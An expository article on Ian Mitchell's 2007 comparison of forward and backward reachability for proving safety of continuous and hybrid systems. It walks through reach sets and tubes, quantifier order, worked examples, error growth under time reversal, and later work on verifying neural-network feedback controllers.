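# Forward and Backward Reachability for Proving Safety: Ian M. Mitchell's 2007 Comparison

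## What reachability analysis computes and what Mitchell set out to compare

Reachability analysis is a way to prove that a system cannot enter a dangerous state. A forward computation finds every state the system can reach from its starting states and checks whether any of them is dangerous. A backward computation finds every state that leads to a dangerous one and checks whether any of them is a starting state. In his 2007 paper *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, Ian M. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, examined whether the two methods are equivalent. Researchers had often assumed they were, mentioning the equivalence only in passing when their algorithm produced one kind of set and their problem called for the other. Mitchell found that the equivalence holds for one kind of safety question but not for another.

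He presented the paper at the tenth Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC) conference, held in Pisa on April 3–5, 2007. It appears on pages 428 to 443 of the proceedings, according to dblp's *10. HSCC 2007*. For lack of space, it omits several proofs and examples and refers readers to a 24-page technical report that Mitchell (2006) had issued under the same title on December 19, 2006. He was an assistant professor at the time, according to the University of British Columbia's *Ian Mitchell* profile, and he specialised in backward computation.

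### The safety problem

Mitchell writes a safety problem as a triple (H, I, T). H is a model of the system, I is the initial set (the states in which the system may start), and T is the unsafe set, or target (the states the system must never enter). A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment.

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The car starts between 50 and 60 metres away, at 18 to 20 metres per second. Those starting states make up I, and T contains every state in which d is zero or less. In the model H, d decreases at rate v, and v decreases at a rate u that the brake sets between 0 and 5 metres per second squared. The system's input is the brake signal over time, and a trajectory is the path that d and v trace together. The safety problem is to determine whether any trajectory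 of H leads from I into T. A proof about H applies to the car only as far as H describes it, so it does not apply if the road is icier than the model allows.

A single simulation can show that a system is unsafe. For example, a car that starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and never brakes hits it after two and a half seconds. Showing that a system is safe is much harder, because I contains infinitely many states and the brake signal can vary in infinitely many ways, so even a million harmless runs don't rule out a collision in the next one. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) gives this as the reason for computing reachable sets, because a simulation checks one trajectory at a time while a reachable set captures a whole group of them. In the 2007 paper, Mitchell accordingly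 reserves the term "reachability algorithm" for techniques that find all the states visited by trajectories from a given set.

### Reach sets and reach tubes

Such an algorithm can compute a reach set or a reach tube. A reach set contains the states that trajectories occupy at one specified time. A reach tube contains the states they occupy at any time up to and including that one, so it always contains the reach set.

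In the car example, the forward reach set at two seconds contains the states the car could be in at that moment. The fastest car, unbraked, has covered 40 metres, and the slowest, braking fully, has covered 26. The remaining distances therefore range from 10 to 34 metres, and the speeds from 8 to 20 metres per second. The forward reach tube also includes every state the car could pass through during those two seconds, so its distances range from 10 to 60 metres. Neither the set nor the tube reaches the obstacle yet. At three seconds both do, because an unbraked car at 20 metres per second has travelled 60 metres.

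The backward versions start from T and follow trajectories back in time. At 20 metres per second with no braking, the car reaches the obstacle within three seconds from every state up to 60 metres away. That stretch overlaps I, so the backward computation finds the same collision as the forward one.

Mitchell warns that authors use these terms inconsistently, as his own earlier work shows. There, he and his colleagues used "backward reachable set" for the states from which a trajectory can enter the target *within* a given time, which is a tube by the 2007 definitions. The distinctions have lasted, and *HJ-Gauss* (2026) still separates forward, backward and "reach set" senses of reachability.

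### Two safety questions

The example so far has allowed the worst possible braking. Whether that is appropriate depends on who controls the brake. In his conference slides, Mitchell (2007) asks whether a trajectory leads from I to T "under some policy for input", and the choice of policy matters a great deal.

If the input is a disturbance, which we don't choose, we want *safety for all inputs*, meaning that no admissible input can bring the system from I into T. *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, another set of slides (Mitchell, 2007), gives noise, the actions of other agents and unknown system parameters as examples, and recommends assuming the worst case. If the input is a control, which we do choose, we only need to show the *existence of a safe input*, meaning that for each starting state in I, some admissible input keeps the system out of T. That input may differ between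 starting states.

In symbols, let ξ(s; z, 0, u) stand for the state at time s of the trajectory that starts in state z at time 0 under input signal u. Over a time horizon t, the two questions are:

- Safety for all inputs: for every z in I, **for every** u, and for every s from 0 to t, ξ(s; z, 0, u) lies outside T.
- Existence of a safe input: for every z in I, **there is some** u such that, for every s from 0 to t, ξ(s; z, 0, u) lies outside T.

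Over any horizon longer than two and a half seconds, the car fails the first test because a driver who never brakes will hit the obstacle. It passes the second because a driver who brakes fully from 20 metres per second stops within 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, with at least 10 to spare, and can then release the pedal. The same triple (H, I, T) is therefore unsafe when the input is treated as a disturbance and safe when it is treated as a control. A car that started 35 metres away at that speed would fail both tests, and Mitchell's slides call such states "doomed".

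Mitchell makes the same division in his abstract, where he describes treating the input in a "worst-case" or "best-case" fashion. This gives him eight objects to compare. Each of the two directions has a set and a tube, and the input can make each of those four as large as possible (maximal) or as small as possible (minimal). Any of the four maximal objects can be used to check safety under all inputs, but only the minimal backward tube always gives the right answer about whether a safe input exists.

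Many real problems have both kinds of input at once, such as a driver and a gusting crosswind, and Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin had treated these as a game between two players. In the 2007 paper, Mitchell considers only a single input. He leaves competing inputs to the technical report, remarking that the negative results for the minimal objects also apply to them.

### Continuous systems, hybrid systems and one strong assumption

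The car is a continuous system, meaning that its state z changes smoothly according to an ordinary differential equation dz/dt = f(z, u), where f gives the rate of change for each state z and input u. Here z = (d, v) and f(z, u) = (−v, −u).

A hybrid system evolves continuously within a mode and jumps between discrete modes. *Eulerian Approaches to Backward Reachability* (Mitchell, 2008) works through an aircraft landing problem in which the pilot can choose among three flap settings. Each setting is a mode with its own equations for velocity, flight path angle and height. Mitchell's 2007 paper describes such systems with a hybrid automaton, which adds to f a list of modes, a domain for each mode (where the system may keep evolving in that mode), guards (where it may jump to another mode), and a reset function that sets the continuous state just after a jump.

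Mitchell assumes that each of these systems has exactly one trajectory over the time interval of interest for a given initial state, initial time and input signal from a suitable class (his Assumption 1). Any uncertainty about the trajectory from a given initial state and time therefore comes from the input.

For a continuous system the assumption is mild. It holds if f is bounded and uniformly continuous and, for each fixed input value, satisfies a Lipschitz condition in z, meaning that the rates of change in two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. Without the Lipschitz condition, more than one trajectory can start from the same state. A standard example is dz/dt = √|z| with z starting at 0. The state can stay at 0 forever, follow z = t²/4, or stay at 0 for any length of time and then leave, and no input determines which of these happens.

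Hybrid systems satisfy the assumption less easily. They must at least be non-blocking, meaning the system never reaches a state where it can neither evolve nor jump, and non-Zeno, meaning it never makes infinitely many jumps in a finite time. Where a guard overlaps a domain, the system could either jump or keep evolving, so the input must determine which happens. In the flap example, real flaps take thirty seconds to extend fully, but Mitchell's implemented model lets them switch instantly, so he had to add timed modes to rule out Zeno behaviour.

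Mitchell himself calls the assumption that every trajectory exists and is unique "rather idealized". He defends it by pointing to his negative conclusions, since there is little point in building a method that gives wrong answers even under that assumption. This seems right for the negative results, because a counterexample among well-behaved systems is still a counterexample when the class grows to include badly behaved ones. The positive results may not carry over in the same way, so anyone applying them to a hybrid model first has to show that its trajectories exist and are unique.

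### The algorithms of 2007

When Mitchell wrote, choosing a direction largely meant choosing a family of algorithms, and the two families had very different strengths.

Lagrangian methods, which borrow their name from fluid mechanics, represent a set by data that move with the flow of the system. Their authors usually described them as forward methods. Le Guernic (2006), in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, presented a good example, joint work with Antoine Girard and Oded Maler. Their system moves in discrete steps, x_{k+1} = Φx_k + u_k, where Φ is a matrix and each input u_k comes from a set U. The reach sets then obey

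Ω_{n+1} = ΦΩ_n ⊕ U,

where ⊕ adds every point of one set to every point of the other. Applying the formula directly to polytopes is hopeless in high dimension, because the number of corners explodes: N steps in d dimensions take on the order of N^{d−1} operations. Replacing each Ω_n by a simpler enclosing shape keeps the cost down, but Φ then acts on the approximation errors as well, and these can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The remedy was to unroll the recurrence into

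Ω_n = ΦⁿΩ_0 ⊕ (U ⊕ ΦU ⊕ … ⊕ Φ^{n−1}U),

so that Φ only ever acts on sets of fixed complexity and never on the accumulated sum. With zonotopes (sums of finitely many line segments) the cost drops to the order of Nd³. A hundred steps of a 200-dimensional system took 136 seconds.

That benchmark is one of two results behind Mitchell's statement that Lagrangian methods had reached hundreds of dimensions. The other is from Han and Krogh's *Reachability Analysis of Large-Scale Affine Systems Using Low-Dimensional Polytopes* (2006), which handled systems "of order over 100". As recently as July 2005, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin knew of no published Lagrangian analysis above dimension six. Still, both results concern linear or affine dynamics, and in *Lagrangian Approaches to Forward Reachability in Continuous State Spaces*, Mitchell (2008) calls the zonotope demonstrations in 100 and 200 dimensions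 "toy examples". Most Lagrangian schemes allowed inputs that enlarge the reach set, but only some could handle inputs that shrink it, as the question about a safe input requires.

Eulerian methods work on a discretization of the state space that does not move with the flow, typically a grid, and were usually described as backward methods. They can handle nonlinear dynamics, and most accept both kinds of input. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension. A grid with 100 points along each axis has a million points in three dimensions, a hundred million in four and a trillion in six. Mitchell reports in the 2007 paper that nobody had shown these methods to scale much beyond four dimensions, and the conference slides include the question "No examples beyond four dimensions?"

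Mitchell's work belongs to this second family. He and his colleagues had represented the target as the region where a function on the state space is zero or negative. They proved that if this function is evolved backward in time using a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, a partial differential equation from differential game theory, the region where it is zero or negative at each time is the backward reachable set. Their software handled one to three dimensions interactively, and they called four or five "slow but feasible".

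These limits are out of date. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that replaces the grid with a neural network in up to 50 dimensions, though it still describes grid solvers as restricted to relatively low-dimensional systems.

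## Which reachable sets prove safety, and which mislead

The eight objects that Mitchell compares differ in the phrases "for every" and "there is some" in their definitions. Logicians call these phrases quantifiers, and their order determines what each object can prove. The two minimal tubes show this most clearly. Over a time horizon t, they are:

- Minimal backward tube of T: all states z such that **for every** u **there is some** s from 0 to t with ξ(s; z, 0, u) in T.
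- Minimal forward tube of I: all states y such that **for every** u **there is some** z in I and some s from 0 to t with ξ(s; z, 0, u) = y.

A state is in the minimal backward tube if a system that starts there must enter T within the time limit under every possible input. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) describes such states as ones that "cannot avoid entering the target set". A state is in the minimal forward tube if, for every possible input, at least one trajectory from I passes through it. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this tube in controller design and describes its states as ones that a trajectory can reach only by passing through the initial set.

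Small changes to these definitions give the other six objects. Replacing "for every u" with "there is some u" turns a minimal tube into a maximal one. Replacing the choice of s with the fixed time t turns a tube into a reach set. In the car example with a three-second horizon, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is in both the maximal and minimal backward tubes when it is 35 metres from the obstacle, but only in the maximal one when it is 50 metres away. If a system has no input, the maximal and minimal versions are the same.

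Mitchell (2011) noted in later slides that whether a maximal or minimal object represents the best or the worst case depends on the context. If the target were a runway rather than an obstacle, a large backward tube would be desirable.

### Safety for all inputs: any maximal object will do

A system fails the test of safety for all inputs if there is some initial state z in I, some input u, some time s up to t and some state y in T with ξ(s; z, 0, u) = y. All four quantifiers are existential, so we can reorder them without changing the meaning. We can therefore collect every state reachable from I and look for one in T, or collect every state that can reach T and look for one in I. In either case, we can take the times one by one or all together.

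This is the reasoning behind two of Mitchell's results. By his Proposition 1, a maximal tube is exactly the union of the maximal reach sets at all times up to t. By Proposition 3, the following statements are equivalent:

- The system is safe for all inputs up to time t.
- The maximal forward tube contains no state of T.
- At every time up to t, the maximal forward reach set contains no state of T.
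- The maximal backward tube contains no state of I.
- At every time up to t, the maximal backward reach set contains no state of I.

Proposition 1 is also useful in practice. Kaynama, Oishi and colleagues (2011) write in *The Continual Reachability Set and its Computation Using Maximal Reachability Techniques* that Lagrangian methods build the maximal tube this way, by computing a reach set at each time step and taking the union.

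To prove safety, the forward reach set must avoid the unsafe set at every time, not just at the end. Suppose a point starts at 0 and moves along a line according to dx/dt = u, where u can vary between 1 and 2, and the unsafe set is the interval from 5 to 5.5. After s seconds the point can be anywhere from s to 2s, so the forward reach set overlaps the unsafe interval from 2.5 seconds until 5.5 seconds. At ten seconds the set runs from 10 to 20 and no longer overlaps the interval. Someone who computed only that last set would conclude that the system was safe, even though every trajectory had passed through the unsafe interval.

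### Why minimal reach sets miss dangers

For minimal objects, even checking the reach set at every time is not enough. The same moving point always has a speed of at least 1, so it reaches 5 within five seconds whatever the input. The starting state 0 therefore belongs to the minimal backward tube for a five-second horizon, but it doesn't belong to the minimal backward reach set at any time. At a constant speed of 1, the point is inside the unsafe interval between 5 and 5.5 seconds. At a constant speed of 2, it is inside between 2.5 and 2.75 seconds. These periods don't overlap, so there is no single time at which every trajectory is inside.

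Even in this small example, the minimal backward tube is much larger than the union of the minimal backward sets. A state z is in the minimal backward set at time s only if the slowest trajectory from z has reached 5 by then and the fastest has not passed 5.5. This requires z + s ≥ 5 and z + 2s ≤ 5.5, which is possible only if s is at most half a second. Together, these sets cover the states from 4.5 to 5.5, while the tube covers everything from 0 to 5.5.

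Mitchell's Proposition 2 establishes that a minimal tube contains the union of the corresponding minimal reach sets and may contain other states as well. The union requires one time that works for every input, while the tube allows a different time for each input. Mitchell's conference slides describe this as a difference in order, with the time chosen first for a reach set and last for a tube. Wetzlinger and Althoff prove the same containment for linear systems with both a control and a disturbance, and also attribute it to the order of the quantifiers.

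For each time, a state outside all the minimal backward sets has some input that keeps the system out of T at that time, but safety requires a single input that keeps it out at all times. Starting from 0, the moving point can go slowly and be short of the interval at 2.6 seconds, or go fast and be beyond it at 5.2 seconds, but it can't get from one side to the other without crossing the interval.

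Mitchell and colleagues had already met this problem in their 2005 work on two-player games. The kind of game they wanted to use could determine only whether a trajectory was in the target at the final moment, so a player trying to avoid the target could win by entering and leaving it before time ran out. They solved this by allowing the opposing player to freeze the trajectory while it was in the target. Being in the target at the end was then equivalent to having entered it at some point.

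Another way to obtain the tube is to combine inputs rather than times. For each input signal, Wetzlinger and Althoff take the set of states that the signal carries into the target at some time within the horizon. The minimal backward tube is the intersection of these sets. With only finitely many signals, the intersection may be too large, but it can still prove safety, because if the larger set contains no state of I, neither does the true tube. For the moving point and a five-second horizon, the two constant signals give the exact tube. Speed 1 gives the states from 0 to 5.5, speed 2 gives those from −5 to 5.5, and their intersection is the states from 0 to 5.5.

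### Why the minimal backward tube gives the right answer

Suppose a state z is outside the minimal backward tube. Negating the tube's definition reverses each quantifier, so some input u keeps ξ(s; z, 0, u) outside T for every s from 0 to t. By definition, u is then a safe input from z. So if the tube contains no state of I, every starting state has a safe input. If the tube does contain a starting state, that state has no safe input, because every input from it leads into T.

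That is the main part of Mitchell's Proposition 4, and it makes the test exact. A safe input exists if and only if I does not intersect the minimal backward tube. The rest of the proposition concerns minimal backward reach sets. If one of them contains a starting state, no input can keep the system safe from that state. If none of them does, a safe input may still not exist, as the moving point shows.

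Kaynama and colleagues point out that the states outside the tube form the viability kernel of the safe region, which is the set of states from which some input can keep the system in that region for the whole horizon. Computing either the tube or the kernel therefore gives the other.

However, Mitchell's 2007 formula for the tube needs a small correction. The definition above starts every trajectory at time 0, as Kaynama and colleagues (including Mitchell) do. The 2007 formula instead starts each trajectory s seconds before time 0 and ends it at time 0, under one fixed input signal. Trajectories of different lengths therefore use different stretches of the signal, and only their endpoints count.

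This can hide a danger. Suppose a system moves right at unit speed from (0, 0) and can steer up or down at unit speed only between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2. One obstacle blocks every height below 0.5 between x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 3, and another blocks every height above 0 between x₁ = 5 and x₁ = 7. No trajectory can avoid both. Now suppose the input signal steers down until time −2 and up afterward, with time measured in seconds. Trajectories that last two to three seconds and end at time 0 steer up and finish above the first obstacle. Those that last five to seven seconds steer down and finish below the second, after passing through the first. Read literally, the 2007 formula therefore leaves (0, 0) out of the minimal backward tube, even though a collision is unavoidable. Mitchell's proof of Proposition 4 follows one trajectory from a single start, so the later definition is evidently the one he intended.

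### Why the minimal forward tube gives the wrong one

It might seem that we could equally well compute the minimal forward tube from I and check whether it meets T. Writing out the two conditions shows why this fails:

- Some starting state has no safe input: **there is some z in I** such that, for every u, there is some s and some y in T with ξ(s; z, 0, u) = y.
- The minimal forward tube meets T: **there is some y in T** such that, for every u, there is some z in I and some s with ξ(s; z, 0, u) = y.

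Only what comes after "for every u" may change with the input. To find out whether a starting state leads to T under every input, we need to fix that state and let the point where the system enters T vary. The forward tube instead fixes the unsafe state and lets the starting state vary.

This can go wrong in two ways. The tube may not intersect T because each unsafe state has some input that keeps all trajectories away from it, but that input may drive them into another part of T. Or the tube may intersect T because every input brings some starting state to the same unsafe state, even though each starting state has an input that would keep it safe.

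In Proposition 5, Mitchell states that the minimal forward reach set and tube "provide no information" about whether a safe input exists. He shows that the tube can meet or miss the unsafe set T whether or not the system is safe. The minimal forward reach set is no more informative, since it also fixes the time in advance.

This verdict applies to initial and unsafe sets in general, but single-state sets can be exceptions. If I contains only one state, the starting state can't vary with the input, so a forward tube that meets T does prove that no safe input exists. If T contains only one state, a forward tube that misses it does prove that a safe input exists. Most safety problems have many states in both sets.

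### Mitchell's example in the plane

Mitchell demonstrates both errors with a system whose state (x₁, x₂) is a position in the plane. It moves right at unit speed, and the input determines its vertical speed:

dx₁/dt = 1, dx₂/dt = u, with |u| ≤ 1.

He takes two initial sets and two unsafe sets, all of them rectangles centred on the horizontal axis:

- I₃ = [0, 2] × [−2, 2] and I₄ = [0, 2] × [−4, 4]
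- T₃ = [5, 7] × [−2, 2] and T₄ = [5, 7] × [−4, 4]

Whether a safe input exists depends on the height of the unsafe set. The hardest starting position is (2, 0), which is closest to the obstacle and level with its middle. From there the system takes three seconds to reach x₁ = 5, during which it can climb or descend by up to 3. This is enough to avoid T₃, which extends 2 above and below the axis, but not T₄, which extends 4. Steering up from the upper half of either initial set and down from the lower half always avoids T₃. Both initial sets are therefore safe with T₃ and unsafe with T₄.

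From a state (x₁, x₂) to the left of the rectangle T₃, the system takes 5 − x₁ seconds to reach the rectangle's left edge, and its height can change by at most 5 − x₁ in that time. It can't get above the rectangle if x₂ + (5 − x₁) ≤ 2, and it can't get below it if x₂ − (5 − x₁) ≥ −2. Both conditions hold when |x₂| ≤ x₁ − 3, so the minimal backward tube of T₃ is T₃ together with a triangle whose base is the left edge and whose tip is at (3, 0). For T₄ the condition becomes |x₂| ≤ x₁ − 1, and the tip is at (1, 0).

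The minimal forward tubes are mirror images of these. A state to the right of I₃ belongs to the tube if every path leading to it came through I₃. Tracing paths back from (x₁, x₂) to x₁ = 2 takes x₁ − 2 seconds, during which the height can change by up to x₁ − 2. All the paths meet the right edge of I₃ if |x₂| ≤ 2 − (x₁ − 2) = 4 − x₁. This adds a triangle with its tip at (4, 0). For I₄ the condition is |x₂| ≤ 6 − x₁, and the tip is at (6, 0). All four triangles are complete within four seconds, so a longer horizon adds nothing.

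With a horizon of ten seconds, the tests give these results:

| Initial set | Unsafe set | Safe input for every starting state? | Minimal forward tube meets T? | Minimal backward tube meets I? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I₃ | T₃ | Yes | No | No |
| I₃ | T₄ | No | No (missed danger) | Yes |
| I₄ | T₃ | Yes | Yes (false alarm) | No |
| I₄ | T₄ | No | Yes | Yes |

In the false alarm, the forward tube of I₄ extends to x₁ = 6 and overlaps T₃. The overlap includes the unsafe state (5.5, 0). The system reaches that state from (2, −3.5) if the input is always +1, and from (2, 3.5) if it is always −1. Every other input also takes the system there from some state in I₄. But from (2, −3.5), the system can go straight instead of steering up, and pass below T₃.

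The missed danger is more serious. A system starting at (2, 0) can't avoid T₄, but the forward tube of I₃ stops at x₁ = 4, one unit short of T₄, which makes the system look safe. The tube leaves out (5, 0), for example, because an input of +1 carries every state of I₃ over it. Even the lowest trajectory has a height of 1 when it reaches x₁ = 5. The same input takes the system from (2, 0) to (5, 3), which is also in T₄.

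The backward tube gives the right answer in all four cases and identifies the starting states from which the system cannot avoid the target. With T₄, these states form a small triangle with vertices (1, 0), (2, −1) and (2, 1), which lies inside both I₃ and I₄. With T₃, the backward tube begins at x₁ = 3 and reaches neither initial set.

A maximal object can sometimes prove that a safe input exists, because a system that is safe for all inputs is safe for any one of them. But this test also rejects many systems that a controller could keep safe. In the plane, the maximal backward tube of T₃ contains (0, 0) because a system that goes straight from there hits the obstacle, even though it has time to steer around it. For each question, the table below therefore lists only the objects that give the correct answer in every case.

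| Question | Objects that always give the right answer | What proves safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety for all inputs | All four maximal objects | A forward object contains no state of T, or a backward object contains no state of I; reach sets must pass at every time up to t |
| Existence of a safe input | Minimal backward tube only | The tube contains no state of I |

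## Swapping the direction of computation, and how errors grow

Someone who needs a backward tube may have only a forward algorithm. This was a problem in 2007 because the Lagrangian methods, which were mostly forward, handled far more dimensions than the Eulerian ones. Mitchell gives a condition in Proposition 6 under which either kind of algorithm can compute either kind of set.

### Running the system in reverse

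The condition is that the system H has a reversed version H′ that retraces its trajectories. Whenever H goes from state z to state y in s seconds, H′ must go from y to z in s seconds. For a continuous system dz/dt = f(z, u), the reversed system is

dz/dt = −f(z, u).

If f meets the conditions that guarantee unique trajectories, −f does too, so we can reverse any such system. In the reversed car system, the distance to the obstacle grows at rate v and the speed grows at rate u.

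By Proposition 6, the forward set of any set S under H is the backward set of S under H′. This holds for reach sets and tubes, both maximal and minimal. Since reversing H′ gives H, the backward set under H is also the forward set under H′. To compute a backward tube of T with a forward algorithm, we change the sign of f and start it from T.

The input signal has to run in reverse too, which Mitchell's notation leaves out. Suppose the car starts 60 metres away at 20 metres per second, brakes fully for one second and then coasts for another. It ends up 27.5 metres away at 15 metres per second. From there, the reversed car returns to 60 metres if the coasting is run first, but ends up at 65 metres if the braking is run first.

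The minimal forward tube, as defined earlier, starts every trajectory at time 0, so after reversal every trajectory ends at time 0. This matches Mitchell's 2007 formula for the backward tube but not the corrected definition, in which all trajectories start together. To compute the corrected tube of T, the forward algorithm must find the states that H′ can reach only by having passed through T within the time limit. A step-by-step algorithm does this if it keeps a state only when the state is in T or all its possible predecessors are already in the tube.

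Even with Proposition 6, the minimal forward tube of I is not a valid safety test. In the planar example, running a forward algorithm on the reversed system from T₄ detects the danger, but computing the forward tube of I₃ with a backward algorithm still misses it.

Hybrid systems are harder to reverse because every jump must also be reversible. The reversed guard must allow a jump back from exactly the states where the forward jump lands, and the reversed reset must restore the state from before the jump. A reset that sets a timer to zero can't be reversed, because the new state is the same whether the timer had reached three seconds or seven.

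Forward trajectories can be unique even when backward ones are not. Hiskens (2005) proved that we can reverse a trajectory through an event if and only if the backward trajectory crosses the switching surface (the boundary that triggers the event) at a nonzero angle. Hiskens also showed that when this condition fails, a family of starting states can lead to the same point at the same time.

### How a small error spreads

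Algorithms can rarely compute these sets exactly, although we have assumed so far that they do. In his slides, Mitchell lists three sources of error: rounding, simplifying the dynamics, and replacing the true set with a larger one that has a more convenient shape. He then examines how the system's motion affects these errors.

Suppose an error shifts the starting state from z₀ to z₀ + δ, while the input signal stays the same. For small δ,

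ξ(t; z₀ + δ, 0, u) ≈ ξ(t; z₀, 0, u) + Σ(t)δ,

where Σ(t) is the sensitivity matrix, the derivative of the state at time t with respect to the starting state. At time 0 it is the identity matrix, and during continuous motion it follows

dΣ/dt = FΣ,

where F is the Jacobian of f, the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to the state, evaluated along the trajectory. If we ignore terms of order δ², the error at time t is at most ‖Σ(t)‖ · ‖δ‖. The factor ‖Σ(t)‖ is the most that Σ(t) can stretch any vector.

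At a jump, Σ changes abruptly. Neighbouring trajectories may reach the switching surface at slightly different times, and in between they follow different equations. Adapting earlier work by Hiskens and M. A. Pai, Mitchell writes the new matrix as

Σ⁺ = R(Σ⁻ + f⁻τ) − f⁺τ, with τ = −(∇ψᵀΣ⁻) / (∇ψᵀf⁻).

The superscripts − and + mean just before and just after the jump. R is the Jacobian of the reset, ψ is a function that equals zero on the switching surface, and τ describes how the jump time depends on the starting state. The denominator of τ measures how fast the trajectory approaches the surface. If the trajectory approaches at one millimetre per second, an error of one millimetre changes the jump time by one second.

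These equations give three ways for errors to grow forward in time. Reversing the system replaces F by −F and R by its inverse, which gives three corresponding ways for them to grow backward:

| Source of growth | Forward in time | Backward in time |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous motion | F has eigenvalues with large positive real parts | F has eigenvalues with large negative real parts |
| Jumps | R has eigenvalues much larger than 1 in magnitude | R has eigenvalues much smaller than 1 in magnitude |
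| Grazing contact | The velocity before the jump is nearly parallel to the switching surface | The velocity after the jump is nearly parallel to the surface that triggered it |

The forward conditions describe systems that are hard to predict at all. Mitchell argues that people rarely build deterministic models of such systems, except for chaotic ones. The backward conditions are much more common because the first two of them describe contraction, in which neighbouring trajectories draw together. He adds that backward grazing is easy to overlook because the relevant surface and velocity belong to different modes.

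For the equation dx/dt = −10x, F = −10 and Σ(t) = e^(−10t). Computing forward for one second multiplies an error of 0.001 by e^(−10), reducing it to less than 0.00000005. Computing backward for one second multiplies the same error by e^10, or about 22,000, increasing it to about 22.

Suppose the unsafe set is the interval from 1 to 2. The states that will be in it after one second range from about 22,026 to 44,053. If an algorithm puts the lower edge of the unsafe set at 0.999, the computed set starts at about 22,004 instead, and a safe starting state at 22,010 is wrongly classified as unsafe. The relative error has not grown, because the true set has stretched by the same factor as the error. But the initial set has not stretched, so an absolute error of 22 can still cause a starting state to be misclassified.

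Jumps can have the same effect. In his slides, Mitchell adapts a model of a rocking block, with a controller that can move the block's centre of mass. The block loses speed when it hits the ground, and this reset is sensitive backward in time when a parameter ρ is much less than 1. If ρ is the fraction of its speed that the block keeps, computing backward divides the speed, and any error in it, by ρ. With ρ = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the speed after impact becomes an error of 0.1 in the speed before it. Forward in time, the switching is not locally sensitive, but whether the block eventually tips over is sensitive to how it starts.

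### The toggle circuit

Mitchell's main example is a real circuit, a high-speed toggle designed by Yuan and Svensson. Its output has twice the period of its input, so a chain of toggles can count in binary. For the chain to work, each toggle's output must also satisfy the next toggle's input constraints.

In 1996, Greenstreet demonstrated a method based on numerical integration in *Verifying Safety Properties of Differential Equations* by verifying that a toggle circuit meets its discrete specification. According to Mitchell, forward reachability showed that, under suitable constraints on the input, the output has twice the input's period and satisfies the same constraints.

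Mitchell simulated a transistor model of the toggle and calculated the eigenvalues of F. Even after he rescaled time by a factor of 10⁻⁸ to allow for the circuit's speed, the most negative real parts were around −1,000 or lower. Contraction this strong makes overapproximation errors negligible almost at once when computing forward, but he estimated that computing backward could multiply them by e^1000 or more during one such simulation. That factor is about 10^434, which exceeds the largest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store, about 10^308.

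This is a prediction from the eigenvalues, and Mitchell reports no attempt at the backward computation. In November 2007, Yan and Greenstreet's *Circuit Level Verification of a High-Speed Toggle* used the forward approach to verify the same design with a seven-dimensional model. It built on a method that Greenstreet and Mitchell had earlier demonstrated only in two and three dimensions.

### Why a different algorithm doesn't help

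Proposition 6 lets us compute a backward tube with a forward algorithm, but Mitchell points out that this doesn't avoid the ill-conditioning, which depends on which set we want and not on how we compute it. A forward algorithm can find a backward tube only if we first reverse the dynamics, which turns contraction into expansion. A backward algorithm that computes a forward set reverses the dynamics twice and so works with the original, contracting system.

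Mitchell expects similar stability problems with Eulerian algorithms, which use a fixed grid rather than following individual trajectories, because their approximations still depend on how the system evolves.

To prove safety under all inputs, we can avoid the difficulty by computing a forward set. But only the minimal backward tube always tells us correctly whether a safe input exists, and it may be very hard to compute accurately for a strongly contracting system with a control input.

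The argument has limits. Mitchell holds the input signal fixed, but in a minimal tube an error may also change which input best avoids the target. The analysis is also local, since it assumes differentiable dynamics and errors small enough that neighbouring trajectories go through the same sequence of modes. An error that grows by a factor of e^1000 can't stay small. The eigenvalues are only warning signs, because when F changes along a trajectory, its eigenvalues at each moment don't fully determine how Σ grows.

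A loss of accuracy need not make a safety proof false. Some algorithms round every error outward, so the computed set always contains the true one. For dx/dt = −10x, such an algorithm might mark the safe state 22,010 as dangerous, but it would never omit a dangerous state. Contraction then makes the computed set too large to be useful, so the proof fails, but the algorithm doesn't wrongly declare the system safe. An algorithm without this guarantee could put the lower edge of the unsafe set at 1.001 and miss the state 22,030, which does end up in the unsafe set.

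### When a neural network is the controller

Many newer systems use a neural network to choose the control at each time step, and reversing the direction of computation can fail for them. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) observed in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* that a change of variables is enough to switch direction in classical systems but not in those controlled by neural networks. The ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. An output of zero could therefore have come from any input that is zero or less, so a set carried back through the unit can become infinitely large. Other units avoid this, but the network's weight matrices may still have no inverse.

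Suppose a system follows x_{k+1} = x_k − ReLU(x_k). Every positive state moves to zero in one step, so no reversed system can recover the original state. This is partly a result of using discrete time, since the continuous version, dx/dt = −ReLU(x), is reversible because positive states approach zero without reaching it. But even when a whole time step is reversible, the network inside it usually isn't, so an algorithm can't trace a set backward just by inverting each layer.

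Everett and colleagues avoided inverting the network. They first ignored the network and computed a box containing every state from which some admissible control leads to the target in one step. Within that box, they bounded the network's output above and below by linear functions, then kept only the states that reach the target under every control between those bounds. They tried this on a two-dimensional system with a small network. Dividing the target into a 2 × 2 grid left clear gaps, but finer grids, up to 16 × 16, covered the target much better.

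This method gives an inner approximation, a set that contains only states sure to reach the target, which is useful if the target is a goal. To prove that a system avoids an obstacle, we need an outer approximation, which includes every state from which the system could hit the obstacle. Nicholas Rober and colleagues computed outer approximations for both linear and nonlinear systems in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022).

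Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, compute both kinds at once for networks with polynomial units instead of ReLUs. Their algorithm inverts a unit only where it can certify that the unit is monotone, meaning that its output always rises or always falls as its input increases. They applied it to a network that approximates a simulated running robot and its controller. The guarantee covers that network, and they checked how the network relates to the original simulator only by experiment.

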